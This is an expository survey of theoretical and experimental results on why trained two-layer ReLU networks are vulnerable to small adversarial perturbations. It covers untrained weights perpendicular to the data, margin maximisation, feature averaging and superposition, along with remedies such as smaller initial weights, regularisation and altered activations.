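Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to this pixel always multiply zero, so they have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent never changes them. After training they still have their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit by brightening the pixel.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this from single pixels to every direction perpendicular to the training data. The paper assumes that the inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ dimensions unused. The network has m hidden neurons, no biases and fixed output weights of ±1/√m, and its first-layer weights start as Gaussian samples with variance 1/d. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weight vector only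 by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value throughout training.

At an input where k of the m neurons are active, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the subspace is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) long, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, this lower bound is about 0.35. The whole gradient of an untrained network of this kind is about 0.71 long.

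Real images fit the assumption only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance of MNIST images, and 216 of 3,072 do for CIFAR-10. The remaining directions hold the other 5%, so training does change the weights along them, though probably slowly.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will flip the sign of the output, so a second theorem gives an explicit perturbation that does. Up to sign, it points along the component of Bubeck and colleagues' universal vector u that is orthogonal to the data subspace, and this direction works for every input in the subspace. The perturbation's length is at most a constant times |f(x)| if the unused dimensions are a fixed share of d and the active neurons that oppose the current prediction are a fixed share of m.

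Training increases |f(x)|, but not by much at the inputs that contribute most to the loss. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))) for a label y of 1 or −1, is almost flat once yf(x) is large. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops when the least confidently classified examples have outputs of about log² d, so the relative perturbation size for those examples is of order log² d/√d. More confidently classified inputs may need larger perturbations.

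The theorem assumes that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for a 28×28 image and about 200 for a 224×224 colour image. The proof needs this condition to ensure that the perturbation pushes every neuron in the right direction despite random interference from the other neurons' weights. Montanari and Wu showed that in random networks a perturbation can succeed even when the interference at each neuron is much larger than the push, so the limit on width probably comes from the proof rather than from the networks themselves.

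A more robust network for the same data is easy to construct. Deleting the perpendicular parts of the weight vectors changes no prediction on the subspace and makes the network completely insensitive to perturbations outside it. Melamed and colleagues analyse two changes to training that come close to this:

- Smaller initial weights. With a standard deviation of 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, which is about 40 times smaller for a 28×28 image, the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√d long. If the output has constant size, a perturbation in those directions must then be about as long as the input.
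- L2 regularisation, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With a learning rate of η, every training step multiplies the perpendicular parts by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 37,000 steps have the same effect as initial weights 40 times smaller.

Experiments on a three-layer network used MNIST images projected onto 32 directions and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. When the first layer's initial weights were divided by larger factors, PGD needed a larger perturbation to change the prediction, both in unrestricted attacks and in attacks confined to directions orthogonal to the data subspace. Attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. Smaller initial weights therefore reduce one source of vulnerability, but not the vulnerability that comes from what the network learned from the data.

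### Networks that stay close to their initial weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while hardly changing any of its weights, which researchers call lazy training. The random-weight argument extends most directly to this case.

The two-layer network of Bubeck and colleagues has N hidden neurons, weight vectors of length about 1 and inputs of length √d. Training can change the output at one input by 1 by moving each active neuron's weight vector only about 2/√(Nd). With d = 784 and N = 10,000, that is 0.07% of the vector's length. At each input, almost all active neurons therefore stay active and almost all inactive ones stay inactive, so training leaves the random gradient largely intact, and it still hardly changes near the input.

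Training also adds a learned part to the gradient. Suppose there are n training inputs, all perpendicular to each other, and training moves their outputs to B or −B according to their labels. A rough calculation gives a learned part of about

(B/2d) · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ),

which is almost the same at every training input. Its length is (B/2)√(n/d). It is nearly perpendicular to the random part, so adding it makes the whole gradient longer. Lazy training can therefore push outputs away from zero but can't flatten the slope that an attacker uses. By a linear estimate, a step of 2√(d/n) along the learned part alone reaches the boundary, however large B is, because larger outputs come with a steeper slope.

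Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) conclude that *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares several kinds of training.

### Large margins, small distances

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the sum y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ is also an adversarial direction in networks whose weights move far from their initial values. They study two-layer ReLU networks with biases on the hidden neurons, trained by gradient flow, which here changes the weights rather than the input.

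The logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights keep lowering the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Multiplying all of a two-layer network's weights and biases by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any output, so only their relative sizes matter. Earlier results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that these relative sizes converge to a candidate solution of the following problem, where θ contains all the weights and biases:

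minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Finding the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 is called margin maximisation because, after rescaling, these are the weights of fixed size with the largest outputs. For a linear function w·x, they are also the most robust weights, since the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. In a two-layer network, however, the smallest weights can put the boundary very close to the examples.

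Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, each of length √d and pointing along a different coordinate axis. Half have the label 1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden neuron per example both give every example an output of exactly 1 or −1:

- In the robust network, neuron j has the weight vector 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each example activates only its own neuron, and every other neuron stays off unless the input moves by at least √d/2.
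- In the fragile network, neuron j has the weight vector xⱼ/d and no bias. At each example, all the other neurons are exactly at the point where they switch on.

In the fragile network, an attacker can add a little of every input with the opposite label. The small contributions of the d/2 opposing neurons together cancel the output after a step of length √2. For d = 784, that is 5% of the input's length, compared with 50% for the robust network. But the fragile network is much better at margin maximisation. If we rescale the two layers of each network to minimise ‖θ‖ without changing the function, ‖θ‖² is about 28 times larger for the robust network.

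### Why one perturbation works for every example

The candidate solutions satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule of setting a derivative to zero to problems with constraints. For a hidden neuron j with output weight vⱼ, they require

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at example i, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is exactly at the switching point. Each λᵢ is nonnegative, and it is zero unless yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1.

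Every weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs, with signs that depend on the labels. Let z be a positive multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each term of wⱼ contributes about λᵢsᵢⱼd to the dot product of wⱼ with this sum, and the cross terms are too small to change the sign. Subtracting z from an input lowers the value of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the value of every neuron with a negative one. This is true at every input, so subtracting the same z moves the output toward the wrong label for all examples with the label 1, and adding z does so for the others.

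Large negative biases could prevent the attack by keeping the opposing neurons switched off, as they do in the robust network. The KKT conditions rule them out because the biases have the same coefficients as the weights. A neuron built from a single training input xᵢ has wⱼ = cxᵢ and bⱼ = c, so its bias is positive and only 1/d of its response to that input. The first part of the attacker's step switches on all the opposing neurons, and the rest reverses the sign of the output.

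Vardi and colleagues prove that the perturbation z flips the network's prediction on every training example, and that its length is at most a constant times √(d/n) if each label covers a fixed share of the examples. The inputs must have length √d, and the number of examples n can be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute dot product between two inputs. With d = 784, this allows 261 perpendicular inputs but typically only about five random ones. For the same data, there is always a network whose predictions withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d.

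Since z depends only on the training data, the same z works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could converge to, regardless of the network's width or initial weights. This offers an explanation for why perturbations transfer between trained networks, which the random-weight theorems do not provide.

The experiments covered much larger training sets than the theorem. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on randomly labeled random inputs of dimension d, with d between 100 and 1,000. They used up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the prediction for every example whose output was within 10% of the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

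However, the networks in the experiment were trained to a loss below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice. The labels were also random, so the networks could only memorise them. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covered new inputs.

### Accurate on new data but still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs from data that a network can learn. The data consist of k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise. If the number of training examples is at least k ln² d and below an extremely large upper limit, networks that satisfy the KKT conditions classify nearly all new inputs correctly.

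If each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the trained networks' predictions on nearly all new inputs. The perturbation points in the direction of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable negative biases is equally accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Like the robust network in the previous example, it responds to only one cluster direction near each input, while the trained network is sensitive to all k.

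The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also robust if the clusters are tight. So the data contain enough information for a robust classifier, and the vulnerability comes from the network and its training. Adding parameters doesn't help, because the theorem holds at every width.

In practice, the theorem applies only to data with few clusters. Even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise is only about 1 unit long, it covers at most two clusters for 28×28 images and about 300 for 224×224 colour images.

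### Neurons that learn averages

The KKT conditions limit what the final network can look like but don't specify what each neuron learns. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that if training starts from very small weights, each neuron learns the average of the cluster centres in one class.

While the weights are still small, their directions change much faster than their lengths. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the training examples that activate it, with a minus sign for those labelled −1. Every active example counts equally, so the neuron tends to settle on the average of the positive clusters rather than on any one of them. Neurons with negative output weights do the same for the negative clusters. In effect, the network ends up with only two neurons:

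F(x) = max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x),

where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the centres in the two classes.

Suppose there are k perpendicular centres of length 1. At a positive centre, F is 1. A step of length 1/√k in the direction S₋ − S₊ subtracts a little of every positive centre and adds a little of every negative one, and together these changes lower F from 1 to 0. The step is 32% of the centre's length for ten clusters and 3.2% for 1,000. A classifier that treats each centre separately can withstand a step of almost 71%, half the distance between two centres.

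Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for ReLU in *Feature Averaging*, in a slightly different setting with fixed output weights. Their theorem covers a finite number of gradient descent steps, which matters because convergence to a KKT point can be very slow. It requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is 10 billion, ignoring constants. In an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the neurons still learned averages.

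Averaging doesn't fully explain the small distances measured on photographs. After subtracting the average colour, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. The images have 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 cluster centres can be perpendicular. Even with that many, the boundary would be 14/√3,072, or about 0.25, away. The median distance measured for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was smaller, at 0.09.

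### Changing the activation or the labels

If equal weighting causes the averaging, unequal weighting might prevent it. Min and Vidal replaced ReLU with the activation

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU value multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x. Early in training, each neuron now turns towards a weighted sum of the examples, where those at a smaller angle to the neuron count for more. With p = 3, the weight is 0.75 at 30° and 0.03 at 80°. The nearest cluster therefore tends to dominate, so different neurons can settle on different clusters.

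Min and Vidal proved that a network with one such neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of almost 71% of a centre's length. They conjecture that training produces this network, and they support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments. On ten artificial clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 3 learned the separate centres and were much more robust to L2 attacks than ReLU networks.

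They also trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell even from odd MNIST digits. Higher values of p made these networks more robust to max-norm attacks, and networks with p > 1 were slightly more accurate than the ReLU network. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't explain this improvement.

Li and colleagues kept ReLU and changed the labels instead. They trained a network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, then combined its predictions into the original two classes. They proved that its neurons learn separate cluster centres and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because some networks predict every cluster correctly but still mix the centres. So the result also depends on which accurate network gradient descent finds.

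| Result | Data | Training | Relative perturbation size | More robust network for the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | subspace with ℓ unused dimensions | gradient descent on the first layer, standard initial weights | size of the output divided by √ℓ | yes, against perturbations outside the subspace |
| Vardi and colleagues | n nearly perpendicular inputs | limit of gradient flow | 1/√n, on training inputs | yes, withstands a constant size |
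| Frei and colleagues | k nearly perpendicular clusters | limit of gradient flow | 1/√k, on new inputs | yes, withstands a constant size |
| Li and colleagues | k perpendicular clusters | gradient descent from small weights | 1/√k, on new inputs | yes, and training on cluster labels finds it |

The relative sizes omit constants. Only the result of Melamed and colleagues relies on random weights that remain after training. In the other three results, the perturbation shrinks as the network combines more examples or clusters, and a higher input dimension matters mainly because it allows more of them.

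### Which arguments extend to deeper networks?

All four proofs are for two-layer networks, but part of the argument by Melamed and colleagues holds at any depth. In every fully connected network, gradient descent changes the first layer's weight vectors only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the parts of those vectors perpendicular to all the training inputs never change. A proof for deeper networks would also have to show that the later layers, which training does change, still pass on the effect of a perturbation. In one experiment, a five-layer network trained on seven points along a line had a decision boundary very close to the line. Smaller initial weights or L2 regularisation made the boundary almost perpendicular to the line.

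In a convolutional network, by contrast, training can change a first-layer filter in every direction. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and training changes them by adding multiples of image patches. Patches from photographs vary in all 27 dimensions, though much less in some than in others.

The convergence results also cover deeper ReLU networks without biases, and the first layer's weight vectors are still combinations of training inputs, but the margin argument is harder to extend to these networks. In a two-layer network, the sign of a neuron's output weight determines whether that neuron raises or lowers the output. In a deeper network, a neuron can raise the output at one input and lower it at another, so a single perturbation is no longer guaranteed to push every neuron the right way.

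Experiments suggest that something like averaging occurs in deep networks. Li and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained ResNet-18 networks with either two-class or ten-class labels. To compare the networks on the same task, they converted the ten-class network's scores into a two-class answer. The network trained on ten classes was more robust to L2 attacks. The same was true on MNIST, where the two groups were even and odd digits.

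Class labels aren't detailed enough to make a network robust, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section were trained with all ten and were still vulnerable. Li and colleagues cite other work in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition systems more robust.

### Features that share directions

In the cluster theorems, networks mix features even though they have enough dimensions to keep them separate. A layer can also mix features because it has too few dimensions. This is called superposition, and Gorton and Lewis proposed it as a major cause of adversarial examples.

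Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with the classes pointing east, north, west and south. An input with one unit of evidence for east is stored at (1, 0). An attacker lowers the evidence for east to 2/3 and raises the evidence for north and west to 1/3 each. East and west partly cancel, so the stored point is (1/3, 1/3) and the network scores east and north equally, even though the input still contains twice as much evidence for east as for north. This perturbation has a length of 0.58. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.71, which would make the evidence for the two classes in the input equal.

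Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks on a task of this kind. They knew the correct class after every perturbation, so they could be sure that each successful attack caused a real error. They also derived the most effective L2 perturbation, which changes each input according to how its class direction lines up with the difference between the two competing classes. The perturbations PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

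This close agreement is expected in a linear network, where the gradient has the same direction everywhere. Stevinson and colleagues' results on transfer are more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

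Crowding among the classes alone has a modest effect. If k class directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the distance to the boundary in the linear model is multiplied by √(m/k). A ResNet-18 that represents 1,000 ImageNet classes in 512 dimensions would lose only 28% of the distance. Interference could have a much larger effect only if networks stored many more features than classes, or if it built up over several layers.

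Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and vulnerability affect each other in small ReLU networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that number would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

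Researchers can't yet measure superposition directly in large networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of features at a time. On ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of an ordinarily trained one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the activations might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions.

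Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But attacks could have this effect for other reasons. A direct test would be to change the amount of superposition in a large network and measure its robustness, but they had no way to do this.
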